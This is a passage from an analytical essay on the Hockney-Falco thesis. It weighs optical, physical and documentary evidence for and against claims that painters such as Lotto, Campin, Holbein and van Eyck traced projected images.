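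The calculation also depends on what the painter moved. Adding exactly 16 cm to the distance is correct if the painter moves the canvas and not the lens, but Hockney and Falco describe moving the lens. If the canvas stays put, the same equations give a first change of about −16% for a lens and −10% for a concave mirror. A different assumed distance would bring either figure closer to the measured one, but the match would then depend more on that assumption.

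About two-thirds of the predicted change is ordinary perspective, which a painter could reproduce without refocusing. Seen from 175 cm, a motif 16 cm further back looks about 8% smaller in any accurate picture. Refocusing shrinks it by a further 4.5%, and only that extra shrinkage would appear as a break.

The border of the carpet is separate evidence. Hockney and Falco laid a regular repeating pattern over it, corrected for perspective, and found that seven units fitted well at the front but the eighth did not fit at all. After a small change of perspective, the same pattern fitted the rest of the border to within 2 mm. The change came at the depth where they had already proposed that Lotto refocused, and half a unit of the pattern was missing there, as if he had fudged the join. This is more impressive than the match between percentages, because two patterns change at the same depth. A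 mirror or lens would cause that, but an irregularity running across the real carpet might too.

The far end of the octagon also looks blurred. Hockney and Falco suggest that Lotto first saw that part of the projection out of focus, and painted it indistinctly to reconcile the sharp image with what he remembered. Stork and colleagues object that Hockney and Falco apply this explanation to no other painting, not even to the other join in the same carpet. They also say that Lotto used a fairly large brush there, which would soften the pattern anyway. The blur fits the optical account, but that account didn't predict that Lotto would copy a blur at one join and not at the other.

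### How regular was the carpet?

All this assumes that the real carpet was regular, to within about 2% by Stork's estimate. According to Diatrope's *Lorenzo Lotto, Husband and wife*, pairs of girls in the Ushak region of what is now Turkey knotted such carpets by hand, working at different speeds and making different mistakes. Traders rolled the carpets, carried them hundreds of miles by donkey or cart, and shipped them to Venice. Stork and colleagues add that the weave had been under tension for months, so the patterns changed shape when the carpet came off the loom.

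Stork first illustrated the problem with a distorted octagon on a surviving carpet. Falco (2016), in *Stork Error Summary*, objected that this one detail was Stork's entire data set, although photographs of at least 100 similar carpets were easy to find. He wrote that the whole carpet was badly warped after centuries of wear, and that straightening its outer border on a computer straightened the octagon too. This was a good criticism, because one damaged carpet shows that a large distortion is possible but not how common it is.

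Twenty years later, Laksono (2025), in *Symmetry and asymmetry in historical "Lotto carpets"*, measured 41 handmade carpets of the type and found several times more asymmetry than Hockney and Falco had implicitly assumed. He concluded that Hockney and Falco were "fitting noise", meaning that their equations described accidental irregularities in the carpet. Stork chaired the session where Laksono presented the work, but its value depends on the measurements, which answer the complaint about a sample of one.

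Laksono's measurements don't answer Falco's point about wear, because the carpets measured have had about five centuries to stretch, whereas Lotto's may have been fairly new. The amount of asymmetry also doesn't show how often a carpet would happen to have two breaks of the right sizes at the right depths. To find out, someone could project photographs of the 41 carpets into Lotto's perspective and fit the three-zone model to each. If many of them fitted as well as the painting does, the painted carpet would be no evidence of tracing. Until someone does that, Laksono's result makes the percentages much weaker evidence of tracing, and the matching break in the border somewhat weaker evidence.

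### Perspective within each zone

Christopher Tyler tested the other half of the prediction, that the pattern should be accurate between the breaks. In *What Perspective Constructions Reveals About Optical Aids*, he calls the perspective of the central pattern "locally haphazard" and says it fits only a painter working by intuition. Stork and colleagues report that Tyler found errors larger than the claimed precision even within a single zone, while the carpet as a whole was coherent. They call this "precisely the opposite" of what several tracings would produce. One would expect this from a good painter who keeps the whole design in view but gets the details slightly wrong.

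In *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, Falco replied that Tyler had treated the octagon as a single projection. Falco meant to rule that out by calculating that a depth of field of 40 cm would need a lens less than 5 mm across. By the depth-of-field formula, this figure implies that the painter would accept a blur of about 0.45 mm. But when Hockney and Falco calculated that Lotto's lens was about 3 cm wide, they allowed him a blur of 2 mm. The formula then gives a depth of field of about 44 cm, enough to cover the octagon without refocusing, so Falco's reply to Tyler works only with the stricter tolerance.

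The reply is also incomplete. Falco could fairly say that he had predicted the lack of a single consistent perspective across the entire octagon, but refocusing between zones doesn't explain the errors Tyler found within a single zone.

Falco and David Graves gave another answer on WebExhibits, that Lotto could raise, lower, rotate and shift the lens as well as refocus it, so the perspective could be complicated without being haphazard. This answers one of Tyler's arguments, that all the vanishing points should lie on the horizon even if the painter moved the optics, because raising the lens a few millimetres relative to the canvas moves the projected horizon by the same amount. But if Lotto could make any of these adjustments at any moment, almost any set of errors could be attributed to a lens, and the carpet would no longer test whether he used one.

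Stork ran a similar check on a simpler carpet in Hans Memling's *Flower Still-life*, painted in Bruges in about 1490. Hockney had noticed that lines in the front half of the carpet meet slightly higher than lines in the back half, and suggested that Memling had refocused between them. Stork and colleagues say that Hockney tested only the lines running straight back. When Stork also drew lines at an angle, he found errors within each half about twice as large as the change between the halves, so refocusing isn't needed to explain that change.

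### Could the projector have worked?

The most technical objection concerns the canvas, which is 116 cm wide. In concave-mirror projection, the canvas and the subject are on the same side of the mirror, so the canvas can block light from the subject. Robinson and Stork (2008), in *Aberration analysis of the putative projector for Lorenzo Lotto's Husband and wife*, built a simple model of the studio in optical design software and traced light rays through it. They found that light from the carpet could reach the mirror only at an angle of 15° or more.

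That angle follows roughly from Hockney and Falco's figures, which put the mirror about 98 cm from the canvas. Light that the mirror reflects onto the middle of the canvas must first pass the canvas at least 58 cm to one side of its middle. The incoming and reflected rays are then about 31° apart, and the mirror must face halfway between them.

A curved mirror turned that far suffers from astigmatism, so lines running in one direction come into focus at a different distance from lines at right angles to them. For this mirror, the standard equations give distances of about 93 and 104 cm. This 11 cm gap is more than twice the 4.4 cm the canvas would have to move to refocus on the next zone. Robinson and Stork found that the resulting blur was about as bad as the blur that had supposedly made Lotto refocus, and that it was similar at every depth, so the image would never have gone in and out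 of focus as the argument requires.

Falco replied to an earlier abstract of this work by showing that the effect was real, and asked whether readers would believe Stork's calculation or their own eyes. John Shadeck, an art education student, used a 50 cm focal length lens from a pair of reading glasses to project an octagonal pattern onto an easel at a magnification of 0.56. Shadeck had to refocus twice, and Falco says the tracing matched Lotto's "to a remarkable degree".

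The demonstration is consistent with the calculation because Shadeck used a lens. A lens stands between the carpet and the canvas, so the canvas doesn't block the light, which can travel nearly straight through. Falco also describes an engineering student who used a concave mirror to project and trace a sharp image of a small van Eyck portrait drawing. But a small flat drawing needs only a small screen, and it has no depth that would require refocusing.

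Robinson and Stork therefore have a strong case against a mirror with the full canvas in place, but Shadeck's tracing leaves a lens possible. A lens would have swapped left and right, but this hardly matters for a symmetrical octagon. If Lotto used a lens, he did so at least several years before the first known description of a dark chamber with a lens, or about 25 years before it by Falco's date for the painting. Shadeck's tracing shows only that refocusing can produce such a pattern. For a fair comparison, someone would have to ask other painters to copy the same carpet by eye and see how often they produced similar breaks.

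The carpet remains the most detailed optical argument in the dispute, but its precise figures make it look much stronger than it is. The break in the border at a matching depth is worth explaining. However, the percentages depend on an assumed distance and on the carpet being unusually regular, and the errors Tyler reported within the zones are evidence against tracing. Falco and Stork also disagree about infrared images of the carpet and entries in Lotto's account book.

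### Campin's bench

The panel of Joseph's workshop in Robert Campin's *Mérode Altarpiece* (about 1425–1430) shows a bench with a back of crossed wooden slats. Hockney and Falco consider this latticework the earliest direct evidence of projection they have found. They first argued that Campin had refocused once, citing the slats' different vanishing points at the front and back. Later they argued for two refocusings, citing small kinks where the slats cross from one zone of focus to the next. They said a painter with a ruler would have drawn the slats straight.

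In *Were optical projections used in early Renaissance painting?*, Stork (2004) proposed a simpler method and demonstrated it with an experiment. Campin could have drawn the bench's frame and ruled the slats diagonally across it, which would account for the change in vanishing point. Stork also tried re-enacting the optical method, which would have required carrying the bench into the sun, and found it extraordinarily complex and exacting.

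Falco did find an error in Stork's argument. Stork had written that every slat crossing the break was "perfectly straight", although Hockney and Falco had already published kinks of 5° to 8°. Stork later accepted the kinks and attributed them to a slightly bent ruler or mahlstick, the rod on which a painter steadies the brush hand. The critics complain that the claim about the chandelier kept changing, but they changed their own account here too.

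They also devised a better test. The bench's slats run in two directions, and Hockney and Falco had shown kinks in only one set. If Campin had refocused at a certain depth, the slats running the other way should bend at that depth too. Stork and colleagues report that Ashutosh Kulkarni and Stork checked and found that they don't. The second set has kinks, but they line up across a range of depths, whereas refocusing would put them all at the same depth. Campin might have traced one set and drawn the other with a ruler, but the kinks are the only evidence that he did.

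Kulkarni and Stork say that a bent ruler accounts for both the angles of the kinks and the distances between them. That is believable only if the kinks are small. A ruler with a 5° bend would be nearly 9 mm off line 10 cm past the bend, and Campin would surely have noticed. But Hockney and Falco stretched their picture of the slats sideways by a factor of three and a half to make the kinks easier to see. If they measured the angles after stretching, the real kinks are only about 1.4° to 2.3°, which a painter could easily miss in an old ruler.

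The missing kinks are a more serious problem for the optical claim than the ruler explanation is, because they are evidence against refocusing even if that explanation is wrong. The dispute has few other cases in which someone worked out what the hypothesis implied for a part of the picture its proponents hadn't used, and then checked that part.

### Holbein's skull

The long smear across the bottom of Hans Holbein's *The Ambassadors* (1533) looks like a skull when viewed along the picture from close to the wall. The skull is 106 cm long and 14.4 cm high, so it takes on normal proportions at an angle of about 8°. Artists can construct such a distorted image, called an anamorphosis, using geometry, but Hockney and Falco think Holbein projected this one.

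They used a concave mirror with a focal length of 41 cm to project a real skull onto a steeply tilted screen. Only a narrow strip was in focus at a time, so they refocused repeatedly and joined the sharp strips. When they squeezed the result back to normal proportions, it had some of the oddities of Holbein's skull, including a jaw that is too long and a top that slopes too steeply. They also noticed that Holbein seems to have painted some features twice, among them two dark hollows above the jaw. Someone who moves the equipment between strips can easily trace the same part again.

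The repeated features are a good choice of evidence because nobody would add them on purpose and a geometrical construction would not normally produce them. However, Hockney and Falco could choose how to tilt the screen and where to refocus, and Stork and colleagues say they had to select these settings carefully to find a line on the jaw whose shape repeats. Hockney and Falco judged it extremely unlikely that Holbein could have reproduced such complex features by accident, but they did not measure how often a skull drawn another way would appear to have repeated features.

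Stork and colleagues offer a rival method that needs no projection. Holbein could have looked at a skull in a slanted flat mirror, drawn its outline on the glass, and transferred the outline to the panel using transparent paper. This would explain the stretching, but it doesn't obviously explain the repeated hollows unless he drew the skull in sections and let them overlap. They also argue that if Holbein had been so fond of lenses and curved mirrors, he would have included them among the painting's many scientific instruments. This argument is weak because a painter doesn't have to show his equipment in the picture.

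### Candlelight in de la Tour

In *Christ in the Carpenter's Shop*, which Georges de la Tour painted in about 1645, the young Christ holds a candle while Joseph works. A candle is far too dim to project a usable image of the people around it. Hockney suggested that de la Tour painted the two figures separately, lighting each with a strong, shielded lamp in the other figure's place. If so, the painting should show a by-product of this method, with shadows on each figure that point back to the other figure's position instead of to the candle.

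Stork tested this with shadows. A straight line from a point in a shadow through the edge that cast it leads back towards the light. He drew five such lines. They met at the candle, so he concluded that it was the only source of light.

Falco (2016) checked the lines one by one in *Stork Data Errors*. One started from a kink in the shadow of the boy's knee, but Falco could find no kink in any reproduction of the painting. Another, from the corner of a block of wood, was more than 15° off. Stork had extended a third, from the boy's toe and its shadow, to nearly twenty times its length, so a tiny error at the toe would become a large one at the candle. Falco also counted at least thirteen distinct shadows that Stork had left out. One corner of the block casts two shadows, which suggests at least two lights.

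Stork admitted an error in the line for the block, though he put it at "a few degrees", and said that correcting it didn't change the result. Falco answered that 40 per cent of the data in a later paper had moved, but that Stork was still claiming the same conclusion. Falco's criticisms of the first analysis are convincing, because five hand-picked lines, two of them doubtful, can't show that there was only one light.

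Later tests did not depend on those lines. Stork and Johnson (2006), in *Computer Vision, Image Analysis, and Master Art*, adapted a method for detecting doctored photographs. Along the outline of a rounded object such as a shin, the surface faces sideways, at right angles to the outline, so an analyst knows which way each part faces. The parts facing the light should be brightest, so a computer can calculate the light's direction from the pattern of brightness. The single light position that fit best was close to the candle. Stork and Yasuo Furuichi then built a three-dimensional computer model of the scene and found that a light at the candle matched the painting much better than one in Joseph's place. An analysis of the floor's brightness also favoured the candle, but less clearly.

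Falco objected that the outline method works in two dimensions and can't separate lights at different depths. He also noted that the boy's stomach is brighter than his collar, although it is twice as far from the calculated light and should be a quarter as bright. The point about depth is right, and the three-dimensional model only partly answers it, because Stork and Furuichi had to guess the shapes of the bodies. The brightness comparison works only if the stomach and collar face the light equally squarely and de la Tour copied the brightness faithfully. Falco himself argues that the boy would have moved and the candle burned down while de la Tour worked, so nobody should expect the painting to be as accurate as a photograph.

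A second light wouldn't be enough to support Hockney's suggestion, which requires lamps in two particular places. Some shadows of tools beneath Joseph do suggest a light away from the candle, but it would be towards Joseph, whereas Hockney's lamp for that half of the picture should have been where Christ is. Stork and colleagues suppose that an assistant held a light over the tools. On balance the tests count against Hockney's arrangement, though they can't exclude a much brighter lamp where the candle is, because shadows show a light's position but not its strength.

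Falco also complained that Stork had written a five-page paper about a five-sentence aside in Hockney's book. Written descriptions of lens projection were almost a century old by 1645, so even proof that de la Tour had traced this scene would not help much in deciding what van Eyck and Campin did.

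## Pinpricks, documents and surviving mirrors

The finished paint of the chandelier and the carpet can look much the same whether the artist used a mirror or a skilled eye. Holes in a sheet of paper and lines covered by paint are more direct evidence of how the artist worked. Written records and old mirrors are less closely tied to any one picture, but they bear on whether a painter in 1430 could have known how to project an image.

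### An enlarged portrait

Van Eyck's only known drawing is a small portrait in Dresden. He made it as a study for an oil painting now in Vienna, using a silverpoint stylus, which leaves a fine grey line on coated paper. The sitter is traditionally said to be Cardinal Niccolò Albergati, though The Art Newspaper's *L'unique dessin connu de Van Eyck exposé à Dresde* (2020) reports that this now seems unlikely. People arguing about optics still use the cardinal's name for the portrait. Stork dates the drawing to 1431 and the painting to 1432, while Falco dates the painting to about 1435.

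The painted head is about 40% larger than the drawn one. Falco says that three regions of the painting are each an accurate enlargement of the matching part of the drawing, but are displaced from one another by about 4 to 5 mm. He and Hockney concluded that van Eyck had used a concave mirror as an epidiascope, a projector for flat pictures. Stork, in *"Opticality" in early Renaissance painting*, sketches the arrangement, with the painting 40% further from the mirror than the drawing. For a focal length of 50 cm, the drawing would be 86 cm from the mirror and the painting 120 cm from it. A flat drawing needs no refocusing, but if the mirror, drawing or painting moved partway through, everything van Eyck traced afterwards would be out of place by the same amount.

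Hockney and Falco have given two reasons for such a movement. The first, according to Stork and colleagues, was that van Eyck accidentally bumped the projector. Stork's group built a projector of this kind, bumped the mirror on purpose, and found the mismatch extremely conspicuous. In 2007 Falco wrote instead that a fifteenth-century lens or mirror would have given a faithful image over only a limited area, so van Eyck had to piece the head together from separate projections. This explanation does not depend on an unnoticed bump, but it fits badly with his and Hockney's estimate that a simple mirror gives a usable image about 30 cm wide. The whole Vienna panel is only about 34 by 27 cm, and the head is much smaller.

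The critics first had to show that a painter could have made the enlargement without a projector. Stork and Duarte (2007), in *Fidelity analysis of mechanically aided copying/enlarging of Jan van Eyck's Portrait*, describe earlier work that compared copying by eye, with a grid, with a mechanical aid such as a reducing compass, and by projection, and ranked the mechanical method first and projection last. But nobody had checked that an artist with a compass could copy accurately enough. Stork and Duarte had a realist artist try it, and the copy was about as faithful as van Eyck's.

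Falco had never doubted that an artist could enlarge a drawing with a compass, and he complained that Stork and Duarte had analysed only one of the three regions and ignored the displacements. Stork and Duarte replied that a painter who can copy this well by eye can also choose where to place an ear. Stork and colleagues add that even accomplished artists often draw the ear too close to the front of the face when they work quickly. They see this fault in the silverpoint, so van Eyck may have corrected it in the painting.

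That is a natural reason to move an ear. It doesn't obviously account for a third region, and free choice can explain any displacement. Critics make the same objection when Hockney and Falco appeal to artistic judgement. The compass doesn't explain the displacements very well either. A painter who measures several features from one misplaced mark will shift them all together, but 4 or 5 mm is a large error for someone using sharp metal points. If van Eyck used a compass, he probably moved these parts deliberately or placed them by eye.

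### The nine pinpricks

In 2005 Thomas Ketelsen and colleagues reported tiny pinpricks in the Dresden drawing. Stork and colleagues count nine, all along the contours. The tips of a reducing compass would leave such holes, but someone projecting the drawing would have no reason to prick it.

The critics say Ketelsen's team concluded that van Eyck used a reducing compass. HNA's *Das Geheimnis des Jan van Eyck*, a review of the catalogue in which members of the team described their work, gives a more cautious account. In the catalogue, they suggest that van Eyck used simple geometry to transfer the design and enlarge it by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. A painter could do this without arithmetic, because the diagonal of a square is √2 times as long as its side. But the painted face is wider than this enlargement would make it, so they suggest that van Eyck also worked freehand.

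The factor of √2 is weak evidence for geometry. A projector can enlarge by any amount and would give this factor only by chance, but over 10 cm of the drawing, enlargements of 1.40 and 1.41 differ by about a millimetre. That difference is hard to measure reliably between two heads whose parts have shifted by several times as much.

Falco had three answers to the pinprick evidence. He thought there were too few holes to account for such a faithful copy. Nobody could date them, so anyone in the previous 572 years might have made them. Ketelsen's team reported that someone had retouched a worn area of the drawing and patched a tear, so other people had certainly handled it. Most importantly, Falco said, the positions of the holes didn't explain the differences between the drawing and the painting. He quoted the team as writing that the holes offered "no explanation for the greater width of the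 face".

The first answer is the weakest, because nine points have 36 distances between them. That is more than enough to fix the main proportions of a head, and the artist can draw the rest by eye. Stork and colleagues add that van Eyck could have taken other measurements without pressing hard enough to leave a hole.

Falco's point about dating is better. Following Ketelsen's team, he says the drawing was in unknown hands until 1841. The Art Newspaper's *Rare Van Eyck drawing to go on display in Dresden* reports that it probably entered the Dresden collection in an album in 1774. Even if it did, earlier owners had more than three centuries to copy it. The critics reply that nobody has produced such a copy, but a copyist's sheet could easily have been lost. The holes still favour the compass, because van Eyck is known to have enlarged this drawing and any other copyist is hypothetical.

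The critics stress that this evidence turned up after both sides had committed themselves. They say it fitted the mechanical explanation perfectly, while Falco could only call it irrelevant. They are right about Falco, but Stork hadn't predicted the evidence either. Before the discovery, he had preferred a grid in *Summary*, saying it explained the features of the two portraits "compellingly". He had considered a reducing compass among other methods, and the pinpricks gave him a good reason to prefer it.

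Comparing the distances between the nine holes with the distances between the same points on the painted face would further test the compass explanation. If van Eyck transferred those points with a compass, their spacing should fit a single enlargement more closely than the spacing of other points does. If they fit no better than other points, a later copyist becomes a more likely source of the holes.

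### Infrared images of Lotto's carpet

Infrared light passes through many pigments that block visible light, so it can reveal lines beneath the paint. Specialised infrared cameras cost over $50,000, but *High-resolution infrared imaging* (Falco, 2010) describes converting an ordinary Canon digital camera for less than $2,000. Falco used it to photograph Lotto's *Husband and Wife* where it hung in the Hermitage. The carpet's reds and yellows became largely transparent, which left the black lines in the octagonal pattern clearly visible at a resolution of about a quarter of a millimetre.

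Falco saw three kinds of line. Those nearest the front are well defined, and he thinks Lotto traced them. They change abruptly to tentative lines in the middle, and then to a few short dashes at the back. The changes come where he and Hockney had already calculated that Lotto refocused. Falco thinks the pattern no longer matched after refocusing, so Lotto hesitated as he tried to make a plausible join.

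A painter working by eye might leave much the same sequence. He would probably establish the pattern carefully at the front, where the triangles are largest and easiest to see. Further back they become smaller and more foreshortened, so he would have more trouble placing them, and by the far edge a few dashes would be enough to guide the brush. He would have less reason to change abruptly at two particular depths. The strength of the infrared evidence therefore depends on how sudden the changes are and whether they fall at the predicted depths.

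Falco was poorly placed to judge this, because he knew where the changes ought to be before he looked. The front zone is only four or five triangles deep, so a difference between one triangle and the next could count as abrupt. A better test would be to ask people who knew nothing of the calculation to mark where the lines change in the infrared image. They could also mark patterned carpets by painters whom nobody suspects of using a lens, which would show how often lines get looser towards the back.

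The tentative lines are also a problem for Hockney and Falco's earlier argument that the pattern shrinks from zone to zone by almost exactly the amount refocusing would cause. To reproduce the new scale so closely, Lotto would have had to follow the refocused image, which would have given him little reason to hesitate. If he was improvising a match instead, he judged the scale in the middle and back zones by eye, and its agreement with the optics is a coincidence. He could have marked a few projected points and joined them by hand, but Falco would then need to explain why Lotto did this in two zones and not in the first.

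Stork and Kossolapov (2011), in *X-ray image analysis of Lorenzo Lotto's Husband and wife*, examined the order of the paint layers using X-rays, infrared and visible light. They found that Lotto painted the black contours and white areas over a broad layer of dark red. The red would have hidden any earlier tracing before he painted the visible pattern, so they concluded that an underdrawing there would have no bearing on the optical claim. They also found no tracing marks, in charcoal or anything else, in the visible layer.

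This makes a tracing beneath the red irrelevant, but Lotto could still have projected the carpet onto the red itself and painted the black lines along the image. Falco had tried projecting patterns onto a screen of the same shade and found them distinct and easy to trace. If Lotto worked this way, the black contours would be the tracing, and we should not expect to find separate marks. The only sign of a projector would then be the firmness of the lines at the front, which a confident painter could also achieve without a projector.

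Infrared is much better at showing where a painter changed his mind. Falco's own image of the *Mérode Altarpiece* shows that Campin painted a window ledge and its hinge before painting the box-like apparatus over them. Billinge and Campbell (1995), in *The Infra-red Reflectograms of Jan van Eyck's Portrait of Giovanni(?) Arnolfini*, found that van Eyck repeatedly altered the couple's faces, hands and feet. He also painted many architectural details late and without any underdrawing. The lack of underdrawing for his chandelier therefore fits his habits, whether or not he had a mirror.

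### When silence counts as evidence

Nobody has found a text from before about 1550 that describes projecting an image of a scene with a lens or mirror, let alone tracing one. How strongly this counts against the practice depends on how likely a record would be if painters had done it. If the practice had a 90% chance of leaving a mention that survives today, finding none should cut the odds that it existed to a tenth of what they were. If the chance was only 10%, the odds should fall only to nine-tenths of what they were.

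The number of people involved matters too. If one workshop had a 5% chance of leaving a surviving mention of projection, we would learn almost nothing from its silence. But if 50 workshops each independently had that chance, the probability that none left a mention would be only about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why silence is weak evidence against van Eyck privately tracing an object or two, and much stronger evidence against the larger claim that projection changed painting from Flanders to Venice.

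Nobody has found the records that Stork says one might expect: a fifteenth-century picture or description of a concave mirror with a long enough focal length, evidence of anyone making or selling one, or a treatise on how to use it, although painters had treatises on geometrical perspective. The art historian Yvonne Yiu looked at early texts on painting that discuss mirrors, and thought their failure to mention projection "speaks strongly against its use". Falco objects in *Ghent Proceedings* (2016) that several of these texts are about self-portraits, for which a projection is useless because the painter can't sit in the sun and trace at the same time. His objection is sound for those texts, but it doesn't apply to any that recommend mirrors for drawing other things.

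The silence of scientific writers about image projection is weaker evidence against its early use than it may seem. Stork and colleagues cite the historian A. I. Sabra, who translated the eleventh-century scientist Ibn al-Haytham and rejected any suggestion that he had projected complete pictures in a dark room. They add that Ibn al-Haytham had no trade secret to protect. But the historian Mark Smith argued that if anyone discovered image projection by the early fifteenth century, it was more likely to be an artist than one of the scholars who followed Ibn al-Haytham's optics. An artist would have discovered it in spite of those scholars' theories, so they could easily have written nothing about it. Smith was defending only the possibility, and said he had never set out to show that Hockney and Falco were right.

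The absence of surviving equipment is also weak evidence against the thesis. Stork and colleagues, arguing against it, quote the historian Wolfgang Lefèvre, who wrote that not a single part of a camera obscura survives even from the seventeenth century. Yet people certainly had such devices by then, because they described them. If none of those lasted, we should not expect a mirror from 1430 to have survived.

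### Trade secrets and Lotto's costly mirror

Hockney attributed the missing documents to secrecy. According to Stork's summary in *No convincing corroboratory documentation*, the suggestion was that painters hid the method because it was a trade secret or might offend the Church. Guild members did have commercial reasons to guard their methods, but the historian Pamela Long found that artists and artisans of the early Renaissance freely announced their discoveries to attract patrons and apprentices. Where secrets did exist, as among the Venetian glassmakers, outsiders knew there was a secret even if they didn't know what it was.

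The HNA review mentions the long search by artists, restorers and scientists for the "secret" of the medium in which Van Eyck bound his pigments. No document settled the matter for them, so a painter's exact methods could go unrecorded. But people did talk about Van Eyck's paint, whereas Hockney's theory requires a secret that left no rumour, even though it would have had to pass between painters in several countries over more than a century. Fear of the Church as a motive for secrecy is also hard to reconcile with some of Falco's own evidence. In paintings of 1352, Tomaso da Modena shows concave mirrors among the belongings of Dominican friars and St Jerome.

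In *More response to Stork*, Falco and Graves offered those paintings as proof that suitable mirrors existed and that people used them for making images. The scholar Robert Gibbs had identified the painted mirrors as reading mirrors, which enlarge small or faded writing. The enlarged image in a reading mirror, as in a shaving mirror, appears behind the glass. No light passes through that image, so it can't fall on a canvas. From the reflections in one of the painted mirrors, Stork estimated a focal length of about 4 cm. To project a half-size image, such a mirror would have to be 12 cm from its subject. Stork admits the estimate is rough, but a short focal length would also suit a reading mirror, because it gives more magnification. The paintings therefore show that concave mirrors existed, but give little reason to think that anyone had one suitable for a portrait.

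Lotto's account book is a more promising document. According to the historian Vincent Ilardi, Lotto paid the enormous sum of 22 Venetian lire in 1549 for a "big crystal mirror" to replace one that had broken. Ilardi concluded from this and other evidence that many artists used mirrors to project images "and/or control the accuracy of their visual observations".

The entry may support only the second half of that phrase. Diatrope objects that the projector Hockney and Falco calculated for Lotto was about 2.5 cm wide and probably metal, whereas this mirror was large, breakable and expensive. Nothing in the entry shows that it was concave. Ilardi himself wrote that evidence for projecting clear images with concave mirrors was "scanty or missing altogether". The purchase also came after *Husband and Wife* on either proposed date, although Lotto had evidently owned the broken mirror for some time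 before. A painter can use a large flat mirror for self-portraits and for checking a picture in reverse.

Stork and colleagues go further and argue that Lotto would surely have written about such a wonderful device in a private notebook if he had owned one. The notebook does contain personal notes as well as payments, but a painter recording what he spent had no particular need to explain how he worked. The lack of any mention therefore adds little to the rest of the evidence.

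### Were the mirrors good enough?

Sara Schechner argued in a conference paper, *Against the Hockney-Falco thesis* (2004), that the mirrors of the time were too crude for projection, and she developed the argument in *Between Knowing and Doing* (2005). If she is right, the question could be settled without the documents.

She gives her reasons in a chapter she later wrote with Stork and others. Medieval metal mirrors were small, dark and slightly convex, because makers cast them roughly and polished them by hand. Concave mirrors were mostly used for starting fires, and had short focal lengths and inaccurate curves. Window glass had bubbles and furrows, and glassblowers produced only convex mirrors. The inaccurate curves matter most, because a misshapen concave mirror gives a blurred image rather than a sharp but distorted one.

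Falco (2004) answered by quoting medieval instructions for making a spherical mirror from "clear iron" and polishing the inside of the curve. The University of Arizona's *Metals* identifies their author as Witelo, who wrote on optics in the 1270s. Falco also cites a manuscript from no later than 1372 on making large, bright, concave steel mirrors. In a sixteenth-century French craft manuscript, translated in Making and Knowing's *A minimal edition of BnF Ms Fr 640 in English Translation*, the writer explains that steel mirrors got their name because makers used to polish them from steel with emery. The writer preferred casting them from copper and tin, which could produce hollow mirrors as well as convex ones.

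Few such mirrors would survive, because metal corrodes. Falco gives the example of a fourteenth-century war hammer that had rusted even inside a museum case in Ghent. He also argues that the armour in many museums shows how well craftsmen could polish metal. Ilardi agreed that historians shouldn't use battered, 500-year-old mirrors to judge what they were like when new. He thought the originals were imperfect but "substantially adequate for artistic practice".

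These replies are convincing about brightness, but less so about shape. If part of a mirror's surface is tilted just a hundredth of a degree from the correct angle, the light it reflects is off by twice that angle. On a canvas 75 cm away, the light lands about a quarter of a millimetre from where it should. Errors of that size in every direction would produce a blur half a millimetre wide. Polished armour can have much worse ripples than this and still gleam. Rust may have destroyed the evidence of how accurate the mirrors were, but that loss doesn't show that they were accurate. The instructions don't show it either, because they describe how to make a mirror but don't record how well one worked.

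Falco also replies that the thesis doesn't depend on mirrors. Craftsmen were producing spectacles in quantity a century before van Eyck, who painted a pair in his altarpiece for Canon van der Paele. A single reading lens of two dioptres has the same 50 cm focal length as the mirror Falco proposed, and he says it would have served just as well. This significantly limits Schechner's argument about mirrors, but a lens good enough for reading may not be good enough for projection. A reader looks through a patch of the lens only a few millimetres wide at any moment, whereas projection uses the whole opening at once, so errors across the lens add to the blur. Covering the edges would sharpen the image but dim it.

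### Falco's home-made mirror

To try to settle the question of shape, Falco set out to make a mirror that matched the calculation for Lotto's carpet, using only fifteenth-century technology. He ground two pieces of metal against each other with five grades of abrasive until one was concave and the other convex. The method works because two surfaces can slide over each other in every direction and stay in contact only if both are parts of the same sphere. Falco concluded that making a suitable mirror was "quite easy".

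Stork and colleagues object to the materials and technique behind Falco's mirror. He used modern brass and aluminium, and nobody in the fifteenth century worked in aluminium. His abrasives were also purer than those available then. More seriously, they say craftsmen introduced this way of grinding only in the seventeenth century, when astronomers needed better telescopes. Earlier lens makers ground glass in copper moulds that they had hammered into a rough curve. If this history is right, Falco's mirror shows how easily someone can make one with a method that van Eyck's contemporaries didn't have.

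Even an authentic mirror would show only that someone could have made one. The critics compare the argument from mirrors to saying that Aristotle could have discovered electric current because he had coins of different metals, parchment, gold wire and salt water, which are all the ingredients of a battery. Nobody thinks he did, because having the parts doesn't mean having the idea of putting them together. Stork supposes that Hockney himself had spent many hours with shaving mirrors before Falco told him that they could project an image.

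A successful re-enactment can still remove an objection. If no fifteenth-century craftsman could have made a good enough mirror, the concave-mirror version of the thesis would be false whatever the paintings looked like. Showing that a craftsman could have made one would make that version possible, but other evidence would be needed to make it probable. The critics' demonstrations have the same limit. The artist who enlarged van Eyck's drawing with a compass showed only that van Eyck could have done so, and the same is true of Nicholas Williams's demonstration for the chandelier. The compass explanation has an advantage because people already knew about compasses and the drawing has holes in it.

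### What the historians rejected

Historians discussed the thesis at a four-day meeting in Ghent in 2003. In 2005 the journal *Early Science and Medicine* published a special issue on optics, instruments and painting from 1420 to 1720, edited by the historian Sven Dupré. Stork and colleagues say the participants unanimously rejected the tracing claim. Falco points out that the meeting had 25 speakers and the issue only eight papers, one of them by Schechner, who hadn't attended. He classified the authors' views of the period before 1550 like this:

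| Author | Main point, as Falco reports it | View of the thesis before 1550 |
|---|---|---|
| Antoni Malet | Kepler later treated artists' pictures as models of visual images | Neutral to slightly positive |
| Mark Smith | Artists were likelier than opticians to discover projection | Neutral |
| Filippo Camerota | Records of optical instruments as perspective devices begin in the seventeenth century | Neutral |
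| Sven Dupré | Leonardo's surviving drawings are not evidence for the thesis | Neutral to negative in his paper, negative in his introduction |
| Yvonne Yiu | Texts on painting do not mention projection | Negative |
| Sara Schechner | Mirrors were too crude | Negative |
| Christoph Lüthy | Direct use of projections is implausible before 1600 | Negative |
| Philip Steadman | Vermeer's use of optics | Not discussed |

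"Unanimous" is too strong, even allowing for Falco's interest in the result. Smith said that Hockney and Falco were "not necessarily wrong". But the neutral historians did not endorse the theory, and by Falco's own account none of the seven who considered the earlier period thought that he and Hockney had proved their case. Dupré concluded that painters were extremely unlikely to have used projections before 1550. Lüthy reported that the meeting had "roundly rejected" the idea that mirrors explained the realism of fifteenth-century Flemish painting.

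Falco also complains that Dupré and Lüthy relied on Schechner's account of the mirrors. If so, their verdicts are not fully independent of hers, and if she was too pessimistic, they probably were too. Yiu's argument from texts and the general lack of documents don't depend on the quality of any mirror.

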